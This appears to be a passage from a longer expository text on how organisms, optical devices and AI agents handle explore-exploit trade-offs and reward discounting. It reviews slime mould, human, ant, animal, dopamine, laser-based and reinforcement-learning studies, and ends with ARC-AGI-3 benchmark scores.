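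Physics also limits how much an agent can compute. By Landauer's principle, one joule can power at most about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bit erasures at 300 kelvin. If each evaluation erases 1,000 bits, one joule at this limit is enough to search 17 steps ahead with ten actions per step. A million joules would extend the search to 23 steps. Reversible computing could in principle avoid some of this energy use, but it would still require time and memory.

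*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities. On this theory, an agent may store information in chemical potential, electric charge or the spin of particles, and irreversible computation uses at least a minimum amount of a physical resource in each case. This minimum is the product of a force and a characteristic scale that both depend on the physical channel. For heat, it is temperature times Boltzmann's constant. Fagan defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent does per unit of information it irreversibly processes.

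The theory challenges the view that intelligence is purely a matter of algorithms, because two machines could run the same algorithm using different amounts of physical resources. But it doesn't argue against substrate-independence itself. Fagan calls the framework "substrate-neutral" and applies the same law to neurons, chips and quantum spins. If the law is right, every substrate needs some minimum amount of physical resources, and that amount varies by substrate.

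The theory also covers quantum measurement and, more speculatively, gravity. The limit on planning requires only that irreversible computation use some minimum amount of a physical resource. For energy lost as heat, this claim rests on Landauer's principle, which is much older than the theory. The minimum doesn't determine how far ahead an agent should look, since that also depends on the problem, the data and the energy available. Even a large difference in energy use between two substrates may have little effect on the depth of an exhaustive search. If two machines consider ten actions at each step and one uses a hundred times as much energy per evaluation, its search will be only two steps shallower for the same total energy.

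## Experiments on living organisms

Theory predicts that an agent should explore more when it has more choices left, and should commit sooner when its options are easy to tell apart. Biologists and psychologists have tested these predictions in people, birds, ants and a single-celled organism with no neurons. Other experiments measure how steeply animals discount a delayed reward, but it is less clear what those measurements mean.

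### A slime mould between two arms

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould made of one giant cell with many nuclei. It lives on the forest floor and spreads out to search for fungi, bacteria and rotting plants to eat. In *Decision-making without a brain* (2016), Reid, MacDonald and colleagues gave it a two-armed bandit problem. They put 25 milligrams of slime mould between two strips of agar jelly, the arms, each 31 millimetres long and made of 1-millimetre blocks. Some blocks contained oats and others were plain. In one version, one arm had four blocks with food and the other had eight. The cell could find out how much food an arm held only by moving along it.

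Reid and colleagues photographed the cells every ten minutes for up to 48 hours and counted the arm whose far end a cell reached first as its choice. In every test with unequal arms, significantly more than half of the cells chose the richer one. When the food was evenly spaced, the cells explored about seven blocks on each arm and then advanced quickly along the better arm. When the food was randomly placed, they explored about 11 blocks before committing. A longer search makes sense because the first few blocks of a random arm are a weaker guide to the rest of it. But the effect may not be reliable, since Reid and colleagues saw no obvious difference between even and random spacing in a version with 8 and 16 food sites.

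The cells also responded to the amount of food in each block. In the hardest test, both arms had eight food sites of varying strength, and the better arm had twice as much oat in total. The cells explored about 12 blocks and then chose the better arm.

The cells seem to have been less sensitive to how easy the arms were to tell apart. By the measure of evidence in the Lai–Robbins bound, one block of the poorer arm provides 0.050 when the arms have 4 and 8 food sites, and 0.138 when they have 8 and 16. A cell that explored only as long as necessary should have committed much sooner in the second case, but the cells explored for about seven blocks in both. Reid and colleagues conclude that the ratio between the arms matters more to the cell than the absolute difference. They expected the test with 11 and 16 sites, where the ratio is smaller, to be harder. The cells didn't explore for longer,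 and by the same measure they had no reason to, because each block provides 0.053, close to the 0.050 for 4 and 8 sites.

### Which rule the cell follows

Reid and colleagues wrote down ten rules that a cell might use to pick its next move and calculated how well each one predicted the recorded movements. The best was a rule they call Relative Successes:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{A_R}{A_L+A_R}$$

Here $A_R$ and $A_L$ are the numbers of food sites the cell has found on the right and left arms, each increased by one so that neither starts at zero.

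If a cell has found food in 6 of 12 blocks on the right and 2 of 4 on the left, both arms look equally rich. The rule still sends the cell right with a probability of 7/10, because the cell has found more food there in total. A UCB rule would favour the left arm, because the cell has sampled it less.

Relative Successes fitted the movements better than the Gittins index, which is the optimal rule for many bandit problems. It also fitted better than the rule Reid and colleagues call Thompson sampling, which chooses arms in proportion to their average rewards, and better than another of their ten rules, "probability matching". They describe probability matching as choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best one, which is the usual definition of Thompson sampling. Relative Successes also fitted better than a rule in which the cell simply senses food in the next block and moves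 towards it, so the cell's past finds do seem to affect its choice.

In simulations the rule did well compared with the best achievable performance, but it would do less well over a very long run. If one arm has half as much food per block as the other, the total food that a cell following the rule finds on the poorer arm grows like the square root of its total on the richer arm. Its regret therefore grows like a square root too. A consistent learner's regret must grow more slowly than that, so the slime mould's rule falls outside the class that the Lai–Robbins bound covers, although this hardly matters over 31 blocks.

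The rule is also easy for a cell to carry out. A slime mould's body consists of many small units that pulse rhythmically. When a unit touches food, it pulses faster, which speeds up its neighbours and draws fluid towards the food. Reid and colleagues suggest that this local reinforcement of the flow could make the cell follow the rule without any part of it comparing the arms. *Decision-making without a brain* (Garnier, 2016), a summary for general readers, says that the algorithm's biological basis remains unknown.

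### A cell big enough for both arms

In a bandit problem, a round used on one arm can't be used on the other. The slime mould may not have been under that constraint. Reid and colleagues used enough of it to cover both arms, so that a preference for one arm couldn't result from a shortage of material. The slime mould could have advanced along both arms at once, but it did so in only 5 per cent of time steps.

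They take this as evidence that the cell really chooses. It could also mean that advancing on two fronts uses energy or fluid that the cell can't spare, whatever its size. In that case the trade-off came partly from the slime mould's body, and an organism that moves differently might not have faced it.

The tests on identical arms also leave some doubt. When both arms had food in every block, the cells on average advanced equally far along each, and Reid and colleagues infer that a cell doesn't commit to an arm unless it has evidence that the arms differ. But the averages would also be equal if half the cells had gone left and half right. The Relative Successes rule predicts that cells will often favour one arm heavily. After 20 moves between two arms full of food, a cell that follows the rule exactly is as likely to have made all 20 on the left as to have made ten on each side.

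### Birds, and people with more choices left

John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor tested great tits on a two-armed bandit in 1978, a choice between two feeding places with different chances of giving food. As Reid and colleagues recount, great tits, pigeons and sticklebacks all learned to use only the better option, and came close to the best performance that the experimenters' models allowed. Simple learning rules can also do well on such problems, so the animals may not have worked out the optimal policy.

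The animals improved over repeated tests, whereas each slime mould cell took the test only once. Reid and colleagues therefore credit the slime mould's performance to evolution rather than practice.

A better test of the theory is to change the number of choices left, as in the example of the two berry patches. Sara Shettleworth and Catherine Plowright applied this idea in 1989 to study pigeons' time horizons on a two-armed bandit. The standard version for people is the Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014.

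In this task a person plays many short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes games of five or ten trials in which the experimenter dictates the first four choices, leaving the player one or six free choices. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the single free choice is a useful baseline because nothing the player learns from it can help later.

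In most bandit experiments, people usually play the machine they like, so the machine they know best is also the one that looks best, and an observer can't tell whether they want points or information. The dictated trials in the Horizon Task solve this problem by letting the experimenter decide what players know. In some games, the player sees one result from one machine and three from the other. The standard error is 8 points for one result and 4.6 for the average of three, so the player can learn more from the first machine. In other games, the player sees two results from each.

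This gives two measures, described in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*. Directed exploration is how much more often the player picks the less familiar machine when six choices remain instead of one. Random exploration is how much more often, in the same comparison, the player picks the machine with the lower average after seeing both equally often. The first resembles the bonus in a UCB rule, and the second resembles the random draws in Thompson sampling.

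Wilson and colleagues found that people do more directed and random exploration when they have more choices left. A player who was merely careless would make as many poor choices with one trial left as with six, so carelessness can't explain the change. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, random exploration can come close to the best possible performance if the right amount of noise is added to the estimated values.

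The two kinds of exploration can vary separately. In the frontopolar cortex experiment, magnetic stimulation of this area at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* describes a reduction in random exploration in older adults. A single species can therefore handle the same trade-off in two ways that use partly different mechanisms.

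In the Horizon Task, people who discounted future rewards more did less directed exploration, but discounting was unrelated to random exploration. The first result is what the theory predicts for impatient agents. However, it is only a correlation between individuals, and some other difference between them could affect both discounting and directed exploration.

People do worse in ordinary bandit tasks, where they keep returning to options that have already proved inferior. Reid and colleagues mention the common explanation that people allow for the possibility that payment rates will change. Switching would then be sensible when rates can change, and a mistake only in tasks like these, where the rates are fixed.

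### Ants that repeat a route

When a colony of the ant *Diacamma indicum* has to move to a new nest, a few ants act as leaders. Each leader guides a nestmate to the new nest, then returns for another. Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues used such moves in *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) to estimate how strongly a leader favours a route it already knows.

Braess's paradox is the finding that adding a link to a network can slow everybody down. In the experiment, two routes joined the nests, each with a short, narrow segment and a long, wide one. Adding a bridge between the routes let ants use only the narrow segments. Suppose a narrow segment takes 2 minutes and a wide one 5, and two ants going in opposite directions each lose an average of 2.5 minutes on any narrow segment they share. Without the bridge, ants on separate routes each need 7 minutes. With the bridge, if both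 ants use only the narrow segments, each needs 9. An ant that swapped one narrow segment for a wide one would need 9.5, so neither gains by changing alone.

Eight colonies moved without the bridge, and their leaders split evenly between the two routes. Eight other colonies moved with the bridge. Most of their leaders favoured the shortest path, and the move took longer per ant.

Bairagya and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a leader wanders at random until it reaches its destination. On its next trip it repeats the route it found with probability $p$, and otherwise wanders again. A random search is most likely to end on the shortest path, so repetition builds up traffic there. A $p$ of 0.69 best fits the leaders' choices (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 0.75). At that rate, a leader makes about three trips on a route before it explores again.

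The estimate depends on the model, in which a leader is as likely to repeat a slow, crowded route as a fast one, and $p$ stays the same however many nestmates are still waiting. Simulated colonies matched the real ones' choices, but Bairagya and colleagues fitted only this model, whereas Reid and colleagues compared ten. An ant that preferred short paths for some other reason might produce similar data. The suggestion that natural selection set the balance is also untested, and Bairagya and colleagues say the paradox may be a by-product of a habit that works well on wide paths.

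The ants show that a common goal isn't enough to reduce how much each individual has to explore. Copies of a program that pool their results can each explore much less. These leaders want the same outcome, but they choose their routes without communicating across the colony.

### Rewards worth half as much after five seconds

To measure discounting, experimenters repeatedly offer an animal a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Most animals take the small reward surprisingly often. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that a reward typically loses half its value when delayed by one to five seconds, in species from apes and rats to guppies. Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green review such experiments in *Delay discounting* and find that a hyperbolic-type curve describes discounting well across species.

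These rates are far too high to reflect an animal's risk of death. If a reward lost half its value every five seconds because the animal might not survive to eat it, the animal would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of surviving another minute. The discount curve is hyperbolic, so it flattens at longer delays, but the drop in the first few seconds still needs an explanation.

The animals in these experiments may be trying to get as much reward as they can with an imperfect understanding of the task, and their choices may not reflect a preference about time. In the 2016 critical review *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, Hayden argues that very little evidence connects these choices with impulsiveness.

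The pause after each reward makes it difficult to tell whether an animal prefers early rewards. Experimenters add this pause to make all trials equally long, because otherwise an animal that took the small reward could start its next trial sooner and might earn more overall. Suppose each trial lasts 10 seconds, and the animal can have 2 drops of juice after 2 seconds or 4 drops after 6. Over the whole trial, the small reward brings 0.2 drops per second and the large one 0.4. If the animal ignores the pause, it gets 1 drop per second from the small reward and 0.67 from the large one. It will then choose the small reward, even though it has no preference for early juice.

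This mistake can also produce the hyperbolic curve. Suppose the animal does count a fixed interval $T$ that comes with every trial, but not the adjusted pause. For a reward $R$ after a delay $t$, it estimates a rate of

$$\frac{R}{T+t}=\frac{R}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

The last factor is the hyperbolic weight with $k=1/T$. If $T$ is five seconds, a five-second delay appears to halve the reward's value. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* makes the general point that maximising a reward rate looks like hyperbolic discounting. The same curve can come from an unknown hazard rate, as in Sozou's model, or from noisy forecasts, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, so we can't tell from its shape alone why an animal takes the early reward.

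Experiments that change the pause after the main reward provide better evidence. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites experiments in which animals discounted less when a signal showed how long this pause would last, or when a small reward at the end made it more noticeable. The delay before the main reward hadn't changed, so part of the apparent impatience must have come from misjudging the pause.

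Monkeys preferred sequences in which the rewards grew larger over time. Discounting alone could explain this only if the discount factor γ were above 1, but the same monkeys showed ordinary discounting in the standard task. The experimenters consider it possible that the monkeys do discount steeply and that something else about sequences outweighs the discounting.

### The same animals in a foraging task

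*Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015) gives evidence that delay tasks don't measure a general preference about time, which should predict an animal's behaviour elsewhere. Four rhesus monkeys alternated between a delay task and a computer game about leaving a food patch, and they were significantly more patient in the game. The discount rate from the delay task poorly predicted when they would leave a patch, while standard foraging equations with no adjustable parameters predicted it well. A monkey that was more impatient than usual on one task on a given day wasn't more impatient on the other.

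Evan Carter and David Redish reported a similar mismatch in 2016 for rats, which valued time differently in equivalent foraging and delay tasks. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* later reported that rats had similar time preferences in both kinds of task. Those rats stayed in patches longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem, much as they favoured early rewards in the delay task. They also took account of how a delay would postpone later decisions.

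The disagreement may come from differences in the tasks each group designed and the equations it fitted. Either way, a single delay experiment isn't enough to determine a species' discount factor γ. Measurements in people look more stable. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, compared choices about delays of seconds, which people sat through, with choices about much longer delays described in words. People who were relatively impatient in one setting tended to be relatively impatient in the other. These stable differences may not be differences in preference, however, because some people may be better at imagining the future.

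### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Brain recordings suggest that an animal may have many discount curves, rather than the single curve assumed in delay experiments. Neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal a prediction error like the one in temporal-difference learning, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which is the difference between what an animal now expects and what it predicted. When an unexpected cue predicts a reward, the error is roughly the reward's discounted value, so a neuron's response to the cue shows how much that neuron discounts the reward for the delay.

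Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four smells with water delivered 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later. They analysed 50 dopamine neurons. Some responded strongly only to the smell that signalled the shortest delay, while others responded almost as much to smells that signalled longer delays. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away keeps 2 per cent of its value for a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and 38 per cent for a neuron one standard deviation above it.

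The neurons' discount factors seem to be lasting properties. Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, where the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discount factors estimated in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.45, but this suggests that the differences between neurons aren't just noise or a product of one task.

Taken together, the neurons' responses fitted a constant γ better than a hyperbolic curve, although the difference wasn't significant for every neuron. A mixture of different constant rates could explain why whole animals appear to discount hyperbolically. If three neurons have discount factors of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.77 per second, the average weight they give to a reward falls to 56 per cent of its initial value over the first second of delay. Between nine and ten seconds, it keeps 76 per cent of the value it had at nine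 seconds, because nearly all the remaining weight comes from the neuron with the highest discount factor. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already presented a model in which many small agents, each with a constant γ, together discount hyperbolically. The mathematics is the same as in Sozou's average over possible hazard rates.

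Having several discount factors also lets a brain separate the size of a reward from its timing. A neuron with γ = 0.5 assigns a value of 0.5 to both a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 4 in three seconds. A neuron with γ = 0.8 assigns 0.8 to the first and about 2 to the second, so the two neurons together can distinguish them. Masset and colleagues recovered the approximate delay of the water from the neurons' combined responses. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, reached a related result in the same month. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where most of them work, describes the neurons as encoding a map of possible rewards across time and size.

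The effect of these signals on behaviour is less clear. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's discount factor and how the mouse licked in anticipation of water, which was their measure of discounting in behaviour. Finding a neuron that discounts steeply therefore doesn't show that the mouse is impatient. If the brain can give more weight to different neurons depending on the task, the animal may have no single γ, which would also help to explain why delay and foraging tasks give different results.

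Other work ties the discount factor, γ, to anatomy. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, work over different time horizons. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces γ to the shape of a circuit's response. A brief pulse of input first raises the activity of dopamine neurons and then lowers it, and γ is the size of the rise divided by that of the fall. With a steady input, the rise and fall overlap and activity settles below its normal level, just as the prediction error $\gamma V-V$ is negative when the value $V$ stays constant and γ is below 1.

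Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, offer another explanation of the regional differences. In their model, learned values fade over time, at rates that vary across parts of the striatum. An animal may therefore appear to discount a cue's value when it is forgetting it.

### Relatives that all die

In each of these experiments, the experimenter creates the trade-off by hiding the rewards on each arm or making the larger reward come later. The results therefore can't show that all optimisers face such trade-offs, but they can show whether very different organisms respond to the terms of the same problem. People explore more when they have more choices left, and a slime mould moves towards the arm where it has found more food. Slime moulds have no neurons, so this kind of response doesn't require a brain.

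Reid and colleagues suggest that most or all biological systems share deep principles of decision-making, and they also hope to learn about ancestral mechanisms from the slime mould. Shared ancestry, however, would make those common principles weaker evidence for substrate-independence. If slime moulds and mammals handle the trade-off in similar ways because both inherited the method from a common ancestor, they count as one solution that has survived for a very long time. Similar methods that evolved independently in separate lineages would be much stronger evidence that the problem itself leads to that solution.

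If shared ancestry gave results from ten species a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the formula for the variance of an average implies that they would be about as informative as results from two unrelated species. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it is probably lower for some traits than for others. For example, the pulsing of a slime mould has little in common with the firing of a dopamine neuron, although both happen in cells with much of the same chemistry.

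Discounting raises a harder problem, because organisms share their circumstances as well as their ancestry. They can all die, they all need energy, and natural selection has shaped them all through their offspring. The models of risk and growth predict discounting under these conditions. An animal that takes the early reward fits the models, but biologists can't compare it with an animal that is immortal or can restore itself from a backup. Experiments on organisms therefore can't show how an optimiser outside these conditions would treat a delayed reward.

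## Tests on optical devices and artificial agents

Machines don't share an ancestor with slime moulds and mammals, and they have no offspring for natural selection to favour. But people design them, sometimes by copying an organism, and decide what counts as a reward.

### A photon that picks the slot machine

Naruse, Berthel and colleagues (2015), in *Single-photon decision maker*, used single photons (particles of light) to choose between two slot machines, L and R. A laser excites a defect in a tiny diamond, which then emits photons one at a time. Each photon passes through a half-wave plate, which rotates its polarisation (the direction in which the light vibrates). A beam splitter then sends horizontally polarised photons to a detector for machine R and vertically polarised ones to a detector for machine L. The device plays the machine whose detector registers the photon.

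A photon polarised at an angle θ from the horizontal goes to R's detector with probability $\cos^2\theta$. At 45 degrees, the device is equally likely to select either machine. At 10 degrees, the photon still goes to L's detector 3 per cent of the time, so the device occasionally selects the less favoured machine. The angle of the plate therefore determines how often the device explores.

A computer sets the angle by keeping a score $S$, which starts at zero. After each play it calculates

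$$S_{t+1}=0.99\,S_t\pm1$$

The device adds 1 to a score if R wins or L loses, and subtracts 1 if L wins or R loses. A motor then turns the plate towards R if the score is positive and towards L if it is negative.

In the main test, L gave a reward on 80 per cent of plays and R on 20 per cent, and the experimenters swapped the rates every 150 plays. Across ten runs, the share of correct choices soon reached 100 per cent. It fell after each swap and recovered in about 50 plays. The scoring rule explains the delay. After 150 plays, mostly on L, the score should be about −47, and Naruse and colleagues report about −45. Once the rates change, the score needs about 57 plays on average to return to zero.

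The factor of 0.99 discounts past results much as γ discounts future rewards. With a smaller factor, the device adapts faster after a swap but makes more mistakes when nothing has changed. The experimenters also tried a narrower range of plate angles, in which the plate could not strongly favour L. The device then did worse whenever L was the better machine, because it chose R too often.

The light supplies a random choice at odds the computer sets. The computer also simulates the slot machines, keeps the score and works out the plate's next angle. Each play takes up to a few seconds, nearly all of it spent turning the plate; the computer's steps take about a millisecond. The randomness comes from quantum physics, but the rewards are ordinary wins and losses, so the device can't achieve the low regret of a learner with quantum reward oracles.

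*Single photon in hierarchical architecture for physical reinforcement learning* (2016) describes a version for four slot machines that uses three wave plates. In this design, each additional machine requires another plate and beam splitter.

### Chaotic lasers

A laser's brightness fluctuates chaotically when some of its light reflects back into it. Naruse, Terashima and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrafast photonic reinforcement learning based on laser chaos*, measured this signal up to 100 billion times a second. Their device plays machine 1 if the signal is at or above a threshold, and machine 2 otherwise.

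The threshold starts at zero, so both machines are about equally likely at first. A win on machine 1 lowers the threshold by one unit, which makes machine 1 more likely next time, and a loss raises it by Ω units. Results from machine 2 do the opposite. The size of Ω depends on the estimated payment rates of the two machines:

$$\Omega=\frac{\hat P_1+\hat P_2}{2-(\hat P_1+\hat P_2)}$$

If the true reward rates are 50 per cent for machine 1 and 10 per cent for machine 2, Ω should be 0.43. A play on machine 1 then moves the threshold in machine 1's favour by an average of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.29 units. A play on machine 2 also moves it in machine 1's favour, by an average of 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.1 = 0.29 units. Plays on either machine therefore shift the threshold towards the better machine by the same average amount. Song-Ju Kim and colleagues call this method "tug of war".

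The device needs the sum of the two rates to calculate Ω, and in their first experiment Naruse and colleagues supplied it. This removes most of the need to explore, because when the rates are known to add up to 100 per cent, a learner can work out one machine's rate by playing the other. The Lai–Robbins bound doesn't apply in that case.

The single-photon device has the same advantage built in. It gives wins and losses equal weight, which is correct only if the two machines' win rates add up to 100 per cent, as they did in its tests. If the machines paid out 90 and 70 per cent of the time, equal weights would push the score towards whichever machine the device was already playing, so it could get stuck on the worse one.

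The second laser experiment was a fairer test, in which the machines paid out on 50 and 10 per cent of plays and the device had to estimate Ω from its own results. With measurements 50 picoseconds apart (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), it chose the better machine more than 95 per cent of the time by its twentieth play. Twenty of these intervals last one nanosecond, which is the basis for the claim that the device adapts at 1 gigahertz, or a billion times a second.

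That is only the speed of the signal. The experimenters recorded the laser's output first, then simulated the slot machines and the threshold on an ordinary computer. In the first experiment, the simulation took about 3 microseconds per decision, or 60,000 times the 50-picosecond interval. Naruse and colleagues point out that the calculations are simple enough for fast electronics to do as the signal arrives. Even then, the reward would have to come back before the next choice, and light travels only 1.5 centimetres in 50 picoseconds. A faster source of random choices would not help a website that has to wait for readers to click.

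| | Single-photon device | Chaotic laser |
|---|---|---|
| What the light supplies | A random choice at odds set by the plate | A fluctuating signal |
| What the computer does | Simulates the rewards, keeps the score, sets the plate | Simulates the rewards, sets the threshold, compares the signal with it |
| Time per play | Up to a few seconds | 50 picoseconds of signal, about 3 microseconds of computing |

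With the same threshold rule, the device learned faster from the laser signal than from computer-generated random numbers or from the laser measurements in shuffled order. Measurements 50 picoseconds apart tend to fall on opposite sides of the average, so while the threshold is near zero, the device tends to alternate between the machines and gets early information about both. If fair coin tosses chose the machines, the first three plays would all be on the same machine a quarter of the time.

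A program could also alternate at the start without a laser. The experiment varied only the source of the numbers, so it doesn't show that the device would outperform other methods, such as a UCB rule. *Autocorrelation effects in a stochastic-process model for solving two-armed bandit problems* (2026) studies the effect of such patterns in a mathematical model.

Later devices can choose among more than two slot machines. *Scalable photonic reinforcement learning by time-division multiplexing of laser chaos* (2018) extends the method by using successive parts of the signal for different comparisons. *Programmable ultra-broadband photonic chaos platform enabled by microwave-chaos-driven electro-optic frequency combs* (2026) reports a system with 16 chaotic channels, one for each of 16 machines. In the example shown, the system settled on the best machine.

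*Parallel bandit architecture based on laser chaos for reinforcement learning* (2022) applies the idea to balancing a pole on a cart, a task with many states, by treating it as many parallel bandit problems. The method adapted in fewer steps than Q-learning, and again did better with the laser signal than with computer-generated numbers. *Massively Parallel Reinforcement Learning with a Chaotic Reconfigurable Clockless Chip* (2026) uses a chip instead of lasers, and cites an earlier decision maker built from atomic switches.

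These devices show that very different materials can carry out a method for solving bandit problems. They are weaker evidence that the problem itself leads optimisers to a common solution. Kim's group based the tug-of-war method on the way a slime mould extends one part of its body while another shrinks, so the laser resembles the slime mould partly by design.

### Agents that pay for information

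In a simulation, an experimenter can change an agent's discount factor γ without changing anything else. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) did this in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, using agents that can buy information before making a final choice.

In the Bandit task, one of four arms is worth 10 and the others are worth 1. The agent can inspect an arm for a penalty of 0.5, with an 80 per cent chance of a correct result, and can make as many inspections as it likes before it pulls one arm. In the Diagnosis task, the agent has to identify which of four conditions is present. Each test carries a penalty of 1 and is also 80 per cent accurate. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50.

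One agent plans only for reward. The other counts information as a reward too, and values an inspection at

$$V=-c+I+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}]$$

where $c$ is the cost of the inspection, $I$ is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the value of its position afterwards. The formula comes from active inference, a theory on which perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. Cooper and Velasquez argue that the theory fixes the weight of $I$ at exactly 1, when $I$ is in nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), so nobody has to tune it.

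They ran 500 trials at each of four values of γ. The gaps below are the information-seeking agent's success rate minus the reward-only agent's, in percentage points.

| γ | Bandit: inspections by the information seeker | Bandit: gap | Diagnosis: tests by the information seeker | Diagnosis: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 | −4.8 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | −3.0 | 6.1 | +1.0 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | +22.0 | 9.9 | +7.0 |
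| 1.00 | 5.2 | +16.2 | 9.7 | +7.8 |

On the Bandit task, the information seeker found the best arm about 60 per cent of the time at the two lower values of γ and about 86 per cent at the two higher ones. The small gaps at 0.90 and 0.95 could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text calls performance "robust" over this range, but its appendix, which contains these results, concludes that heavy discounting removes the advantage.

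Cooper and Velasquez say the change occurs because a low γ makes the effective horizon shorter than the number of inspections needed. That can't be the whole explanation, because γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps and the agent needs only about five inspections.

The loss from delay explains it better. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of the best arm expects 6.4 from pulling it. Waiting one more step reduces that by 5 per cent, or 0.32, at γ = 0.95, but by only 0.06 at γ = 0.99. A yes-or-no inspection with 80 per cent accuracy provides at most 0.19 nats of information. The bonus for information is therefore larger than the loss from delay at γ = 0.99 and smaller at γ = 0.95.

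A higher success rate did not always bring much more reward. At γ = 0.99, the information seeker earned 6.23 on the Bandit task and the reward-only agent 5.53. On Diagnosis the two were almost equal, at −1.56 and −1.65, because the extra tests reduced reward by nearly as much as avoiding mistakes increased it. In a simpler task with a small penalty for errors, the information seeker was right more often (97 per cent of the time against 90) but earned less because it gathered too much information.

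The effect of a weight of 1 also depends on the units in which the designer measures reward. If the designer counts in cents instead of dollars, every reward and cost becomes a hundred times larger, while the information in a test stays the same. The bonus then hardly affects the agent's choices. Peterson and Verstynen's theory of curiosity has a similar problem because it also needs a common scale for information and reward.

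The gap was widest in a task where the agents used noisy scans to find a target on a grid of 64 squares, planning only two steps ahead. The reward-only agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time and the information seeker 66.5 per cent. One or two scans barely narrow down 64 squares, so scanning looks useless in a two-step plan. A reward-only agent that could plan far enough ahead would find scanning worthwhile. But a short plan can also cancel the benefit of the bonus. On Diagnosis, the two agents did about equally well with two-step plans, and the information seeker did better only with three-step plans.

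### Artificial foragers

Programs also have to decide when to leave a place where rewards are running out. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested three learning programs in a two-dimensional game with two patches. On its $n$th step in a patch, the program gets a reward of $30e^{-0.01n}$, and it gets nothing while it travels. By the marginal value theorem, it should stay for the number of steps that maximises

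$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}30e^{-0.01i}}{x+n}$$

where $x$ is the distance between the patches. This works out at about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and 40 steps when they are 9 squares apart.

One program, DreamerV2, learns a world model, which predicts how the game will change and what rewards will follow. It trains partly on sequences of events that this model generates. The other two, PPO and R2D2, learn directly from playing the game. Each program trained for 1.5 million steps on four layouts, with the patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart.

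DreamerV2 came close to following the rule. In at least three of the four layouts, the best length of stay was within or near the middle half of its results, although it tended to stay slightly too long, as many animals do. PPO was far from the rule in every layout. It stayed longest on average in the layout where it should have left soonest, and it took roundabout routes between the patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

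All three programs faced the same trade-off, because each extra step in a patch delayed the richer rewards of the other. PPO and R2D2 handled it badly. An observer who saw only PPO's behaviour might wrongly conclude that travel time didn't matter in this game.

Discounting can't explain much of DreamerV2's overstaying. It makes a longer stay worthwhile because the next patch's rewards come later, but with the γ of 0.995 used in training, the best stay increases by only about one step, even in the layout with the longest journey. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the program's limited view of the game and the randomness in its choices may contribute to the overstaying.

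They credit DreamerV2's success entirely to its world model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the programs also differ in many other ways and nobody tuned their settings for the task. For instance, PPO's optional bonus for varying its actions was set to zero. A stronger test would compare one program with and without a world model.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests whether AI systems can explore. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but no instructions and no stated goal. It has to discover by acting what each action does and how to win. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, gives the scoring rule for a level as

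$$\min\left(\frac{H}{A},\,1.15\right)^2$$

where $H$ is the number of actions a typical human needs and $A$ is the number the system used. A player that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent. The benchmark's designers have therefore put a price on exploration, since an action that only gathers information counts as much as any other. They have also put a price on time without using a discount factor.

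Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's model with the foundation's standard software. A system equally efficient on every level would get that score by using about a quarter more actions than a typical human.

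GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with different software around it. That software includes features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The large difference suggests that efficient exploration depends on how well a system keeps track of what it has already tried, as well as on the model that picks the actions.

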